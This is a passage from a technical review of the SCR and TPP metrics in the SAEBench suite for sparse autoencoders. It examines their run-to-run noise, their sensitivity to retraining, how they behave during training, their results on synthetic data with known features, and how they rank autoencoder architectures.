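| SCR, *N* = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 | 0.050 | 0.032 |
| TPP, *N* = 10 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| TPP, *N* = 20 | 0.045 | 0.016 | 0.063 | 0.036 | 0.023 |
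| TPP, *N* = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 | 0.048 | 0.031 |
| TPP, *N* = 500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 | 0.023 | 0.015 |

The two Gemma Scope autoencoders have five runs each. At *N* = 10, the smaller one's SCR score is 0.113 higher, well above the threshold of about 0.012 calculated from their pooled noise. Its TPP score is only 0.012 higher, below the threshold of 0.019, so even ten runs do not establish which autoencoder has the higher TPP. At *N* = 500 they do, because the TPP difference grows to 0.055 and the threshold falls to 0.012.

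A threshold limits false alarms but can still miss real differences. If two autoencoders truly differ by exactly 0.031 on SCR at *N* = 10, a single run of each will show a difference above the threshold only about half the time. The 5 percent false-alarm rate also applies only to a single comparison. Seven equally good designs form 21 pairs, and on average about one would pass the threshold by chance.

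The thresholds may be too strict because they assume independent runs. SAEBench trains its probes on the language model's own activations and can reuse them for every autoencoder, so two autoencoders evaluated in the usual way use the same probes and texts. A random draw that raises one score may therefore raise the other too. If their errors have correlation $r$, the variance of the difference is $2\sigma^2(1-r)$. A correlation of 0.5 would lower the single-run SCR threshold at *N* = 10 from 0.031 to 0.022, but Chanin does not report this correlation. However, a shared probe that happens to favour one design will favour it in every comparison made with that seed.

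### Retraining the autoencoder

Retraining a sparse autoencoder can change it considerably. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in the random seed used to set their starting weights. For an autoencoder with 131,000 latents trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features recurred across seeds. The features of TopK autoencoders depended on the seed more than those of ReLU autoencoders, even at equal sparsity.

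SAEs with different latents can still get similar scores. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the features that recur across training runs carry most of the signal needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable features individually have little effect, and often reflect a small group of directions that each run divides up differently. If gender is mostly in stable latents, the SCR score should stay fairly similar after retraining. But if a run divides gender among more than the *N* latents that SCR ablates, the score will fall, as it does with feature splitting.

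Ablating two latents with similar directions can change a model's output in different ways. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, matched latents between autoencoders trained from different seeds on image models, then ablated each latent and its match separately. Li counted a pair as equivalent if the difference between the two changes in output was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12 and 70 percent of pairs met this threshold, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. Some failed because latents with similar directions were active on different parts of an image. Ablating two "female" latents could likewise have different effects if they respond to different biographies, although Li did not test language models.

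*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) reports 95 percent confidence intervals for SCR over five runs, which appear to be separate trainings. With 20 latents ablated, a single TopK autoencoder for Pythia-160M scored 0.63 ± 0.13 on professors and nurses, and 0.54 ± 0.26 on surgeons and psychologists. Assuming the usual t-based interval, ± 0.13 implies a standard deviation of about 0.11 between runs. If all eight of SAEBench's pairs varied independently by this much, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.04. That is several times the noise from reseeding on Gemma Scope, though the two figures come from different models and autoencoders.

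On Gemma-2-2B, the intervals were about as wide for three of the four profession pairs, and two of the average scores were negative. Gadgil and colleagues always ablated latents for gender. Gemma's biased probes usually have little room to improve when gender is the signal being removed, so small changes in accuracy would have moved the score a lot.

### Four similar Matryoshka autoencoders

In his retraining study, Chanin tested whether the benchmarks could identify the best of several settings for one design. He trained four Matryoshka variants for Gemma-2-2B, each from three seeds, for 300 million tokens. The variants differ only in how many sizes they draw at random for their nested dictionaries at each training step, from one to four.

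After a warm-up period, each of the 12 runs contributed nine checkpoints, for 108 scores per metric. Chanin divided the variation in these scores into three parts: the variance between the variants' means, the average variance between seeds of the same variant, and the average variance between checkpoints of the same run. The table gives each part's share of their sum, and the number of different variants that ranked first across the three seeds:

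| Metric | Variant | Training seed | Checkpoint | Different winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, *N* = 10 | 9% | 45% | 46% | 3 |
| SCR, *N* = 20 | 15% | 68% | 17% | 2 |
| TPP, *N* = 10 | 10% | 13% | 77% | 3 |
| TPP, *N* = 20 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 3 |
| TPP, *N* = 500 | 5% | 1% | 94% | 1 |
| sae-probes, one latent | 27% | 8% | 65% | 2 |
| Squared reconstruction error | 39% | 0% | 61% | 1 |

At *N* = 10, the choice of variant accounts for 9 percent of the variation in SCR and 10 percent in TPP. On both scores, a different variant ranks first for each training seed. A researcher who had trained each variant once could have recommended any of three variants, depending on the seed.

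The three different winners are weak evidence on their own. If each seed picked one of four variants at random, the chance of three different picks would be 1 × 3/4 × 2/4, or 38 percent. Chanin makes this point too and uses the winners to illustrate the small variant shares. In his simulation of pure noise, the variant share exceeded 10 percent in about 2 percent of trials and exceeded 20 percent in less than one in a thousand. He therefore counts a share between 10 and 20 percent as weak evidence of a real difference.

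That simulation treats all 108 scores as independent, which makes SCR look better at separating variants than it is. Checkpoints from one run share a training seed, so nine checkpoints are not nine separate trials. Each variant's mean averages three seeds, so even if the variants were equally good, the variance between their means would be about a third of the variance between seeds. For SCR at *N* = 20, a third of 68 is 23, which is more than the observed 15. The apparent weak evidence for a difference between variants is therefore no more than the training seeds alone would produce. The same is true at *N* = 10, where the expected variance is 15 and the observed variance is 9.

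TPP at *N* = 10 does somewhat better, with about 4 expected and 10 observed. That is about two and a half times the expected figure, but a standard F-test would require roughly four times to rule out chance at the 5 percent level. At *N* = 500, TPP separates the variants consistently. The seed contributes only 1 percent of the variation, and all three seeds give the same winner. The variant share is low because the score changes a lot between checkpoints, partly because of a steady trend over training that affects every variant. The consistent winner may not be the better autoencoder, since TPP at this setting falls as training proceeds.

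Three seeds per variant give only rough estimates of these shares, and the study covers only one language model, one layer and a fairly short training run. It shows that SCR and TPP, at their usual settings, could not reliably distinguish between these four variants, which may be almost equally good.

### What one run per autoencoder can support

Many comparisons of designs use one training run and one evaluation per autoencoder. The thresholds for reseed noise are only a minimum for these comparisons, because they leave out the variation from retraining. Repeating the evaluation is faster than retraining. In Chanin's experiments, an SCR or TPP evaluation took 20 to 40 minutes on an H100, while training one autoencoder took about 3 hours for 300 million tokens and 12 hours for 1.5 billion. But if the training seed accounts for most of the spread, as it does for SCR at *N* = 20 among the Matryoshka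 variants, repeated evaluations will mostly give a more precise score for a single autoencoder, which may score unusually high or low for its design.

Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing designs at several sparsity levels, which partly substitutes for retraining. Each level requires a separately trained autoencoder, so a consistent lead is more convincing than a single win. If two equally good designs each had an even chance at every level, one or the other would win at all six levels about 3 percent of the time. The real probability is probably higher, because shared probes can favour the same design at each level.

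*Aligned Training* (2026) tests a method for making latents more stable. On Gemma-2-2B, it reports that standard training has a "marginal advantage" in SCR at an L0 of 110 or less, but another seed could easily reverse so small a difference. At higher L0 the new method leads, and its lead widens steadily, which is harder to attribute to noise.

Large differences can exceed all three kinds of spread. Gadgil and colleagues combined eight autoencoders trained from different seeds into one. On Gemma-2-2B, the combined autoencoder's TPP was 0.016 ± 0.001, compared with 0.096 ± 0.016 for a single autoencoder, and five runs are ample to detect a sixfold drop. TPP probably fell because the combined dictionary contains near-copies of each latent, so ablating a fixed number of latents removes less of any concept.

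Chanin found a similar contrast when he compared BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders at two sparsity levels. After removing each run's smooth trend, he divided the spread between the four autoencoders' scores by the remaining jitter between checkpoints. The ratio was 3.5 to 3.9 for SCR with up to *N* = 20 latents ablated, so the differences clearly exceeded the jitter. It was only 1.5 for SCR at *N* = 50 and above, and between 1.1 and 1.6 for TPP at *N* = 5, 10 and 500. He trained each autoencoder only once, so the ratios do not include variation between training seeds.

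Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that some of their metrics are noisy, but report that Matryoshka autoencoders lead other designs on SCR by 30 to 40 percent. On a score of about 0.26, that lead would be 0.08 to 0.10, roughly three times the single-run threshold at *N* = 20, so reseed noise alone is unlikely to explain it.

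## Whether the scores agree with known quality

A score can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, an evaluator needs autoencoders whose quality is known independently of the score. Chanin obtained them by breaking a good autoencoder on purpose, saving copies of autoencoders as they trained, and training others on artificial data whose features he knew in advance.

### Deliberately broken autoencoders

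Chanin made two broken counterparts of the 16,000-latent Gemma Scope autoencoder. One keeps the encoder and shuffles the decoder vectors among the latents. The other has random weights and a firing threshold tuned to give an L0 of 124.5, almost the same as the original's 124.7. He evaluated each version three times:

| Autoencoder | SCR, *N* = 10 | TPP, *N* = 10 | RAVEL | Sparse probing | sae-probes | Automated interpretability |
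|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.208 ± 0.025 | 0.046 ± 0.029 | 0.697 | 0.858 | 0.881 | 0.790 |
| Shuffled decoder | −0.002 ± 0.039 | 0.004 ± 0.008 | 0.290 | 0.857 | 0.881 | 0.790 |
| Random weights | −0.002 ± 0.001 | 0.002 ± 0.004 | 0.291 | 0.744 | 0.745 | 0.694 |

SCR and TPP fall to about zero for both broken autoencoders, the one with a shuffled decoder and the one with random weights, and this is the best evidence in their favour. Sparse probing and automated interpretability do not detect the shuffled decoder at all, because they depend only on when the latents fire and not on their directions. They do detect the random weights, but a random autoencoder still gets 0.744 on sparse probing, which a casual reader could mistake for a mediocre result more easily than an SCR of zero.

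Chanin describes all these drops as well outside the noise. That is true of SCR, whose drop of 0.21 is about eight standard errors if the ± figures are standard deviations over the three runs. TPP falls by only 0.042 when the decoder is shuffled, which is 2.4 times the standard error of 0.017. With three runs on each side, the drop would need to be about 2.8 standard errors to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. TPP probably detects the damage, but at *N* = 10 the intact autoencoder's score is already so low that it can hardly fall further.

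The damage is also extreme. Any score based on ablation should fall sharply when the decoder vectors no longer match their latents, and a score that didn't would be useless. Passing this test shows that SCR can distinguish a working autoencoder from a worthless one, but researchers mostly want to compare autoencoders that all work.

#### Random autoencoders that did well

The matched sparsity of Chanin's random autoencoder matters. In the 2024 tests by Karvonen and colleagues, the untrained ReLU autoencoder did relatively well on TPP without a judge, but it had an L0 of about 9,000. This is expected, because it had 18,432 latents and a ReLU latent with random weights is on about half the time.

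A rough calculation shows how such an autoencoder can score above zero. The calculation assumes that each latent starts with the same unit vector in its encoder and decoder. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with the probe's weights. But the evaluator ablates the best-aligned latents, and the top 50 of 18,432 would have cosines of about 0.07. Together they would account for about 50 × 0.07² × ½, or 12 percent, of the gap between the probe's outputs for the two classes, with the ½ included because each latent is on half the time. Because the evaluator picks these latents for one class's probe, ablating them would affect that probe more than the others, which would raise the TPP score.

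At an L0 of 124.5, each of Chanin's random latents is on for less than 1 percent of tokens on average, so the same arithmetic gives a TPP score near zero. The two results are therefore compatible. Meaningless latents can raise the TPP score if enough of them are active, so comparing very dense autoencoders with sparse ones is unsafe even when none of them is random.

#### Autoencoders for an untrained language model

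In a different experiment, done for SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues randomised the language model and trained the autoencoders normally. They trained TopK autoencoders with about 16,000 latents on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, and others on the same layer of a copy of the model with its initial random weights. Each autoencoder was trained on 100 million tokens. The autoencoders for the trained model did much better on sparse probing and SCR, but those for the random model did better on TPP.

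Karvonen and colleagues caution against concluding from this that TPP is a poor measure. They designed it to compare autoencoders for the same model, and probes on a random model start out much less accurate than on a trained one. In their sparse-probing test, probes on the raw activations reached 94 percent accuracy for the trained model and 84 percent for the random one.

The lower starting point makes the comparison doubtful, but it doesn't obviously explain the direction of the result. If TPP's probes differed by a similar amount, they could lose at most 44 points before falling to chance on the trained model and 34 on the random one, which would favour the trained model. The lower starting point could explain the result only if a weaker probe has more texts close to its cut-off, so that removing a little evidence changes more answers. This is plausible, but Karvonen and colleagues don't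 test it.

A random network still passes on information about which words a text contains, and a latent that fires on "teeth" may be enough to separate dentists from accountants. If so, a language model can get a high TPP score without having learned anything about professions. This doesn't affect comparisons within one model, as the reply says, but it weakens the case for treating TPP as a measure of how well an autoencoder separates the concepts a model has learned.

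### Progress during training

Training should make an autoencoder better, so a valid score should rise during training. Karvonen and colleagues used this as one of their own sanity checks in 2024. They evaluated six TopK and six ReLU autoencoders for layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B at five points in a run of 200 million tokens, ablating up to 50 latents. On average, both scores rose. The autoencoders reached 85 percent of their final SCR score within the first 20 million tokens. On TPP, the TopK autoencoders reached 80 percent of their final score by then, while the ReLU autoencoders took 62 million tokens.

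Chanin trained for much longer. He took two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka autoencoders for layer 12 through 1.5 billion tokens each and fitted a straight line to each score from 100 million tokens onwards. These are the slopes for TPP, in points of score per billion tokens:

| Autoencoder | *N* = 10 | *N* = 20 | *N* = 50 | *N* = 100 | *N* = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, L0 of 50 | +0.010 | −0.017 | −0.048 | −0.046 | −0.030 |
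| BatchTopK, L0 of 100 | +0.028 | +0.014 | −0.029 | −0.056 | −0.062 |
| Matryoshka, L0 of 50 | +0.025 | +0.002 | −0.021 | −0.028 | −0.026 |
| Matryoshka, L0 of 100 | +0.039 | +0.007 | −0.021 | −0.029 | −0.046 |

With longer training, TPP rises on all four autoencoders when ten latents are ablated (*N* = 10) and falls on all four when 50 or more are. In his introduction, Chanin lists TPP getting worse with training among the failures at the usual settings. His own slopes contradict this at *N* = 10, which he calls canonical, and for three of the four autoencoders at *N* = 20, which SAEBench uses for its headline score.

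SCR also falls on all four autoencoders at *N* = 50 and above. At *N* = 10 it falls only on the BatchTopK pair, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens, or 0.09 and 0.05 over the 1.4 billion tokens that the lines cover. Both declines exceed 0.031, the smallest difference that can be reliably detected by comparing two single evaluations of a Gemma Scope autoencoder. Each line also draws on 24 checkpoints, so evaluation noise is an unlikely explanation. It is less certain that another BatchTopK training run would show the same decline, because Chanin trained each of the four autoencoders only once.

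#### Two different stretches of training

The 2024 result and the audit's are compatible, since a score that rises steeply at first and then falls slowly would fit both. Most of the rise that Karvonen and colleagues saw was over by 20 million tokens, and Chanin's results begin at 100 million. The two studies overlap only between 100 and 200 million tokens, where the earlier one has a single checkpoint, at 200 million. They also used different layers, dictionary sizes and designs, so some of the difference may be unrelated to training length.

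Karvonen and colleagues evaluated SAEBench's TopK and ReLU autoencoders at checkpoints up to 500 million tokens and found that many metrics reached most of their final score by 50 million and improved slowly afterwards. This finding describes the suite as a whole, so it is weak evidence about SCR or TPP in particular. Chanin's 300-million-token runs are noisier than his longer ones but have the same pattern: TPP rises for small *N* and falls for large *N*, and SCR falls for large *N*.

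#### Would an untrained autoencoder score higher?

Chanin infers from the declines at *N* = 500 that the scores imply "an untrained SAE is better than a trained SAE". His slopes can't support this because they start at 100 million tokens, when the autoencoders are already far from untrained. He saved a copy of each autoencoder before its first training step, but left those copies out of every analysis of the training runs.

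Chanin has shown that more training lowers the scores, but not that an untrained autoencoder would score higher than a trained one, and most of the existing evidence suggests it would not. Chanin's sparsity-matched random autoencoder scored about zero on both measures at *N* = 10, and the scores in the 2024 study rose, on average, from a checkpoint taken before any training. At *N* = 500, the steepest TPP decline is 0.09 over the whole run, and the two Gemma Scope autoencoders score 0.35 and 0.40. If the BatchTopK autoencoders start from a similar level, an untrained one would have to score more than 0.25 to overtake them. No published result rules this out at such a large *N*, and the dense random autoencoder of 2024 is a reason not to dismiss it.

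A decline in SCR also does not prove that the score is wrong. Training rewards reconstruction, and a late-stage autoencoder could improve its reconstruction by letting narrow latents absorb general ones. Its concepts would then be less well separated, and SCR should fall. The main evidence against this is that sae-probes, automated interpretability and the part of RAVEL that tests whether attributes can be changed separately all improve steadily in the same four runs. None of them measures exactly what SCR does, but RAVEL should detect some of the decline if separation were getting worse.

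The dependence on *N* suggests a different explanation. Training may gather a concept into fewer latents, so that a fixed *N* of 50 or 500 increasingly removes latents that have little to do with the concept. In the toy case, the best *N* was the number of latents that held the concept. For TPP, an evaluator could check this explanation by measuring the accuracy lost by the targeted probes and by the other probes separately at each stage of training. If the other probes' losses grew, removing the surplus latents would be the cause.

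### Synthetic data with known features

Chanin used artificial activations with known true features to determine which of two working autoencoders is better. Tests on broken autoencoders and checkpoints can't establish this. The activations come from a generator that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built in *SynthSAEBench* for comparing autoencoder designs.

The generator has 16,384 features. Each is a fixed direction in a space of 768 dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. On average, a feature has a cosine of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. To produce an activation vector, the generator selects which features are on, multiplies each one's direction by a random strength, and adds the results and a constant offset. About 34 features are on in each vector. The most common features are on in up to 40 percent of vectors and the rarest in 0.05 percent.

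Two-thirds of the features are arranged in 128 trees that imitate how concepts nest. A feature for "golden retriever" can be on only if its parent, "dog", is on, and "dog" only if "animal" is. Features with the same parent, such as "dog" and "bird", can't be on together. Each tree has three generations below the root, with four children per parent, which gives 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 features per tree and 10,880 in all. Nested and correlated features are known to cause absorption and hedging in autoencoders for real models.

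#### Two measures of true quality

Because the true directions are known, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso can compare an autoencoder with them directly. Their mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different true feature, choosing the pairs so that the directions agree as closely as possible overall. It is then the average absolute cosine between partners:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{(j,i)} |d_j \cdot t_i|$$

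where $d_j$ is a latent's decoder vector, $t_i$ is the true direction paired with it, both have length 1, and $M$ is the number of pairs. A value of 1 means that every latent points exactly along a true feature.

F1 measures how closely a latent's firing matches the presence of its best-matching feature. Suppose a latent fires on 100 vectors, and the feature is present in 80 of those and in 160 vectors overall. The latent's precision is 0.8 and its recall is 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / 1.3, or about 0.62. Chanin averages F1 over all latents.

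F1 and MCC can give different results. As L0 increases, latents fire more often when their feature is absent, so F1 falls for most SAE designs. MCC stays level or rises gently because it doesn't depend on firing. Chanin counts a benchmark as successful if it follows either measure.

He trained 35 autoencoders with 4,096 latents each, using five designs at seven L0 levels from 15 to 45. The designs were ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. The 35 autoencoders had MCC values from 0.56 to 0.79. He also added three broken autoencoders and a perfect one, whose decoder vectors are the 4,096 most common true features and whose activations are exactly right.

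For SCR, one feature stands in for profession and another, from a different tree, stands in for gender. The biased probe is trained only on vectors in which profession and gender are both present or both absent. Some tasks use "either of two features" instead of one feature, because a human concept may not correspond to a single direction. For TPP, four features with the same parent stand in for four professions.

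#### What the correlations show

These are the rank correlations between each score and the two measures of quality, for the 35 trained autoencoders:

| Score | Measure of quality | *N* = 10 | *N* = 100 | *N* = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | MCC | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| SCR | F1 | +0.41 | −0.34 | −0.42 |
| TPP | MCC | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP | F1 | −0.69 | −0.57 | −0.49 |

If SCR scores and known quality roughly follow a joint normal distribution, a rank correlation of 0.65 means that SCR puts about 73 percent of pairs of autoencoders in the right order. A correlation of −0.64 means it orders only 27 percent correctly, so a researcher would do better to choose the autoencoder with the lower score. The correlation is already negative at *N* = 50, where it is −0.31.

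At *N* = 10, SCR has a respectable correlation of +0.65 with MCC. That falls between the two correlations for sparse probing, which Chanin calls reasonably well calibrated. At its usual setting of 16 latents, sparse probing correlates with MCC at +0.49 for single features and +0.87 for combinations of features. SCR's correlation also depends on the probe's batch size, and the default of 16 gives the best result.

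TPP at *N* = 10 is unrelated to MCC and ranks the autoencoders in almost the reverse order of their F1. The +0.60 correlation with MCC at *N* = 500 overstates the agreement. A score that simply rose with L0 would tend to correlate positively with MCC and negatively with F1, as TPP does at *N* = 100 and 500. On Gemma-2-2B, Karvonen and colleagues found that TPP favours autoencoders with an L0 above 400, well outside the usual range. Correlations computed separately at each L0 would show how much of the +0.60 remains, but with only five autoencoders per level they would be very rough.

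Chanin also ran TPP on rare features, which he assumed an autoencoder with 4,096 latents would not have learned. He expected no correlation with quality, but the correlations with MCC were +0.42, +0.75 and +0.71, higher than for the common features. He suggests that TPP is responding to latents that mix common and rare features. However, a rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. The scores could follow the same order as MCC even if they were all close to zero, and they would then correctly show that the autoencoders had learned little about the rare features.

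#### How a perfect autoencoder can lose

At *N* = 10, the perfect autoencoder has a lower SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. This is the most troubling synthetic result because noise in the measure of quality cannot explain it. The perfect autoencoder's MCC and F1 are both exactly 1.

Some of the loss may come from ablating ten latents when the cue has only one or two. SCR's refusal to retrain the probe provides another explanation. Suppose the cue adds 3 to the probe's output when it is present and the intended label adds 2. In training, the probe sees totals of 5 (both present) and 0 (neither), so it will place its cut-off at about 2.5. On a balanced set it then behaves as follows:

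| Present in the vector | Right answer | Before ablation | All of the cue removed | Half of the cue removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label and cue | Yes | 5.0, yes | 2.0, no | 3.5, yes |
| Label only | Yes | 2.0, no | 2.0, no | 2.0, no |
| Cue only | No | 3.0, yes | 0.0, no | 1.5, no |
| Neither | No | 0.0, no | 0.0, no | 0.0, no |
| Accuracy | | 50% | 50% | 75% |

When the oracle probe is 100 percent accurate, removing the cue completely gives an SCR of 0, while removing half of it gives 0.5. After complete removal, the probe still ranks every vector correctly, but its threshold is wrong, so it classifies everything as negative. Retraining the probe, which SHIFT allowed but SCR omits, would correct this.

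The same mechanism could make the correlation negative at large *N*, where good autoencoders remove the cue most thoroughly, but Chanin's results don't establish that it does. If so, part of the failure may be specific to the synthetic task, in which the cue is either present or absent. Biographies, by contrast, contain both feminine and masculine words. Ablating latents for both moves women's and men's biographies towards each other, so the cut-off should stay closer to the right place. It could still shift if an autoencoder's ten chosen latents were mostly for feminine words.

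#### The swing from +0.90 to −0.10

Chanin repeated the test on three altered versions of the generator. One gives features more variable strengths, one halves how often they are on, and one makes them 1.5 times as frequent. For each he trained five new autoencoders and drew one set of tasks. The correlations of SCR with MCC at *N* = 10 were:

| Generator | Trained autoencoders | Trained only | With broken and perfect ones |
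|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35 | +0.65 | +0.64 |
| More variable strengths | 5 | +0.90 | +0.64 |
| Features half as frequent | 5 | +0.30 | +0.55 |
| Features 1.5 times as frequent | 5 | −0.10 | +0.13 |

Chanin gives the swing in SCR's correlation from +0.90 to −0.10 as a main reason to distrust the score, and writes that the swing is far larger than noise in the choice of tasks could explain. Five autoencoders are too few to support that claim. Swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.90. If SCR's true correlation were about 0.65 on every version, a sample of five autoencoders would give −0.10 or less roughly one time in ten, and at least one of three such samples would do so about one time in four. In his list of limitations, Chanin says that the swing mixes real differences between the generators with noise from the single draw of tasks.

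For single features, sparse probing's correlations on the same three versions swing just as widely, at +0.90, 0.00 and +1.00. Chanin attributes the zero to an irregular relationship between MCC and L0 on that version, not to a fault in sparse probing. That may well be right, but a sample of five is too small to rule out similar accidents for SCR. The results with frequent features are a warning that deserves a larger test. The reversal at large *N* on the original generator is much stronger evidence because it comes from 35 autoencoders and three draws of tasks.

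TPP correlates better with MCC when the broken and perfect autoencoders are included. At *N* = 10, the correlation is then +0.18 on the original generator and between +0.65 and +0.77 on the other three. However, these autoencoders make up four of the nine in each sample, and they are easy to tell apart from the rest.

#### How far synthetic features resemble real ones

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend the generator by pointing to patterns it shares with real language models. Matryoshka autoencoders recover its features best despite poor reconstruction, while matching pursuit reconstructs best but recovers features poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU are nearly equal. Ordinary probes detect the features better than any latent does, with an F1 of 0.97 against 0.88 for the best autoencoders.

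These parallels make the generator more credible than a toy one with ten features, but they can't fully validate it as a test of SAEBench. Part of the evidence that Matryoshka autoencoders have better latents on real models is their lead on SAEBench's metrics, which include SCR and TPP. It is therefore partly circular to use that lead to validate the synthetic data and then use the synthetic data to test SCR and TPP.

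Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the generator represents every feature as a straight direction, although some concepts in language models may not take that form. They also say that its settings are informed guesses, because nobody knows the right number of features or how strongly they should overlap and correlate. Such choices can matter a great deal. On a different synthetic set-up, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, even though they explained about 71 percent of the variance in the activations.

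For SCR and TPP, the most important difference between synthetic and real models is probably the size of the concepts. A synthetic cue is one feature or a choice of two, so ablating ten latents is more than enough, while gender in a biography may take dozens. Ablating 500 latents also removes 12 percent of a synthetic autoencoder's dictionary but less than 1 percent of a Gemma Scope autoencoder's 65,000. SCR's correlation with quality could therefore turn negative at a much larger *N* on real models than on synthetic ones, and we can't infer that *N* from the synthetic results. They do show that the sign of the correlation can depend on *N*, and on a real model nobody can check whether a given *N* is above or below the point where it reverses.

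Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present the generator as a minimum standard, because an autoencoder design that fails when all features are straight directions is unlikely to work on a real model. Documentation for the tool, Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench*, also calls it a complement to SAEBench, not a replacement. The minimum-standard argument is weaker when the generator is used to test a benchmark, because Chanin had to invent tasks to replace the biographies and reviews, and a score might fail on those tasks for reasons that don't arise in the original.

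### The advice to avoid both scores

Based on these tests and the noise between repeated runs, Chanin advises researchers to stop using SCR and TPP. The abstract listed by the ICML conference also says they "should not be used to evaluate SAEs".

The case against these scores is strongest for TPP with few latents ablated and for SCR with many. At *N* = 10, TPP is mostly noise, and its ranking of the synthetic autoencoders is unrelated to how well they recovered the features' directions. SCR at *N* = 50 or more falls during training and gives higher scores to worse autoencoders on synthetic data. The evidence does not fully support the advice against using SCR at *N* = 10. At that setting, SCR detects both kinds of broken autoencoder, correlates with MCC about as well as the sparse probing that Chanin recommends, and declines during training on one design but not on the other. However, it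 ranks the perfect autoencoder low, and there is no way to tell whether ten latents is the right number for a real concept.

Karvonen and colleagues, who invented the scores, never recommended relying on them alone. In 2024, they also urged users to monitor the scores during training. Chanin essentially ran that check for longer than they had, and by their standard the declines at large *N* are a reason for concern.

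Karvonen and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. The criticism comes partly from inside the project, since Chanin co-authored SAEBench. The software's PyPI description lists SCR and TPP among the suite's evaluations, alongside the newer sae-probes test, but it dates from early May 2026, shortly before the audit, and so is too early to reflect any response.

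## What the rankings of architectures show

Researchers want SCR and TPP mainly to help them choose which kind of autoencoder to train. In SAEBench's results for Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka autoencoders score highest on both. Their lead on SCR is probably real, but it depends on sparsity, dictionary size and the language model. Most of the other designs have nearly the same scores.

### The published order

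Karvonen and colleagues trained seven autoencoder architectures on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. In their main comparison, they use autoencoders with about 65,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and ablate 20 latents. At an L0 of roughly 40 to 200, Matryoshka autoencoders rank first on both SCR and TPP, and ReLU autoencoders rank last. TopK, BatchTopK, gated, JumpReLU and P-annealing autoencoders fall in between. Their March 2025 announcement of the suite says that these five are often difficult to tell apart on SAEBench's metrics, so the results don't firmly rank, say, gated autoencoders against TopK ones.

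Ranking the architectures by reconstruction gives a different order. When L0 is below 100, BatchTopK autoencoders preserve the language model's predictions best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and ReLU. Matryoshka autoencoders are fifth of seven, so a researcher who looked only at reconstruction would not have chosen them.

Bussmann and colleagues report the same lead on SCR and TPP in the paper that introduced the Matryoshka design. They trained one autoencoder at each of five sparsity levels, from an L0 of 20 to 320, and do not state how many latents they ablated. They used SAEBench's baseline autoencoders for comparison, and two of the four authors also worked on SAEBench, so the two papers are closer to one result than to two independent ones.

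The SAEBench paper presents its scores as charts, but Sarawatula and Klindt (2026), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, give numbers for ReLU and TopK autoencoders they trained with the same software library. Averaged over Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M and two dictionary sizes, with 20 latents ablated, the ReLU autoencoders scored 0.176 on SCR and 0.021 on TPP, while the TopK autoencoders scored 0.311 and 0.141. The SCR difference of 0.135 is more than four times the 0.031 needed when comparing two single evaluations. This supports ReLU's last place, although the autoencoders were not matched on L0. The TopK autoencoders had an L0 of 80 or 160, while the L0 of the ReLU autoencoders was determined by a sparsity penalty.

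### Where the order changes

Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka autoencoders are often no better than the others. One likely reason is that a main purpose of their nested dictionaries is to prevent feature absorption, and Karvonen and colleagues find less absorption at higher L0.

Sparse autoencoders with an L0 above 400 tend to score higher on TPP, but not on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a very sparse autoencoder has to pack several concepts into each latent, which would make them harder to separate. This problem should lower SCR too, so it does not explain why the two scores differ. Having many active latents may itself raise TPP, since an untrained autoencoder with thousands of active latents also did relatively well.

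Whatever the cause, a fair TPP comparison needs closely matched L0. Researchers can set L0 directly for TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders, but for ReLU, gated, JumpReLU and P-annealing autoencoders they set a penalty and may miss the intended L0. A gated autoencoder meant to have an L0 of 160 might end up at 250 and outscore a TopK autoencoder on TPP merely because it is denser.

The Matryoshka lead on SCR also disappears on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model's weaker representation of concepts such as professions. Another possible explanation is that the two models' scores measure the removal of different concepts, as the 2024 scores for Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B did. If SCR measures the removal of gender on Pythia-160M but profession on Gemma-2-2B, a design that isolates professions well could score higher on Gemma-2-2B without scoring higher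 on Pythia-160M.

Karvonen and colleagues base their main conclusions on Gemma-2-2B because it is closer to the models people use. That is reasonable, but it means the Matryoshka lead on SCR comes from one layer of one language model.

### Larger dictionaries

When the number of ablated latents is fixed, SCR falls for most designs as the dictionary grows from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, but it generally rises for Matryoshka autoencoders. The Matryoshka lead is therefore widest at 65,000 latents, and according to Karvonen and colleagues, it may shrink or vanish at smaller sizes. SCR and TPP also fall as dictionary size increases in Gemma Scope, whose autoencoders have up to a million latents.

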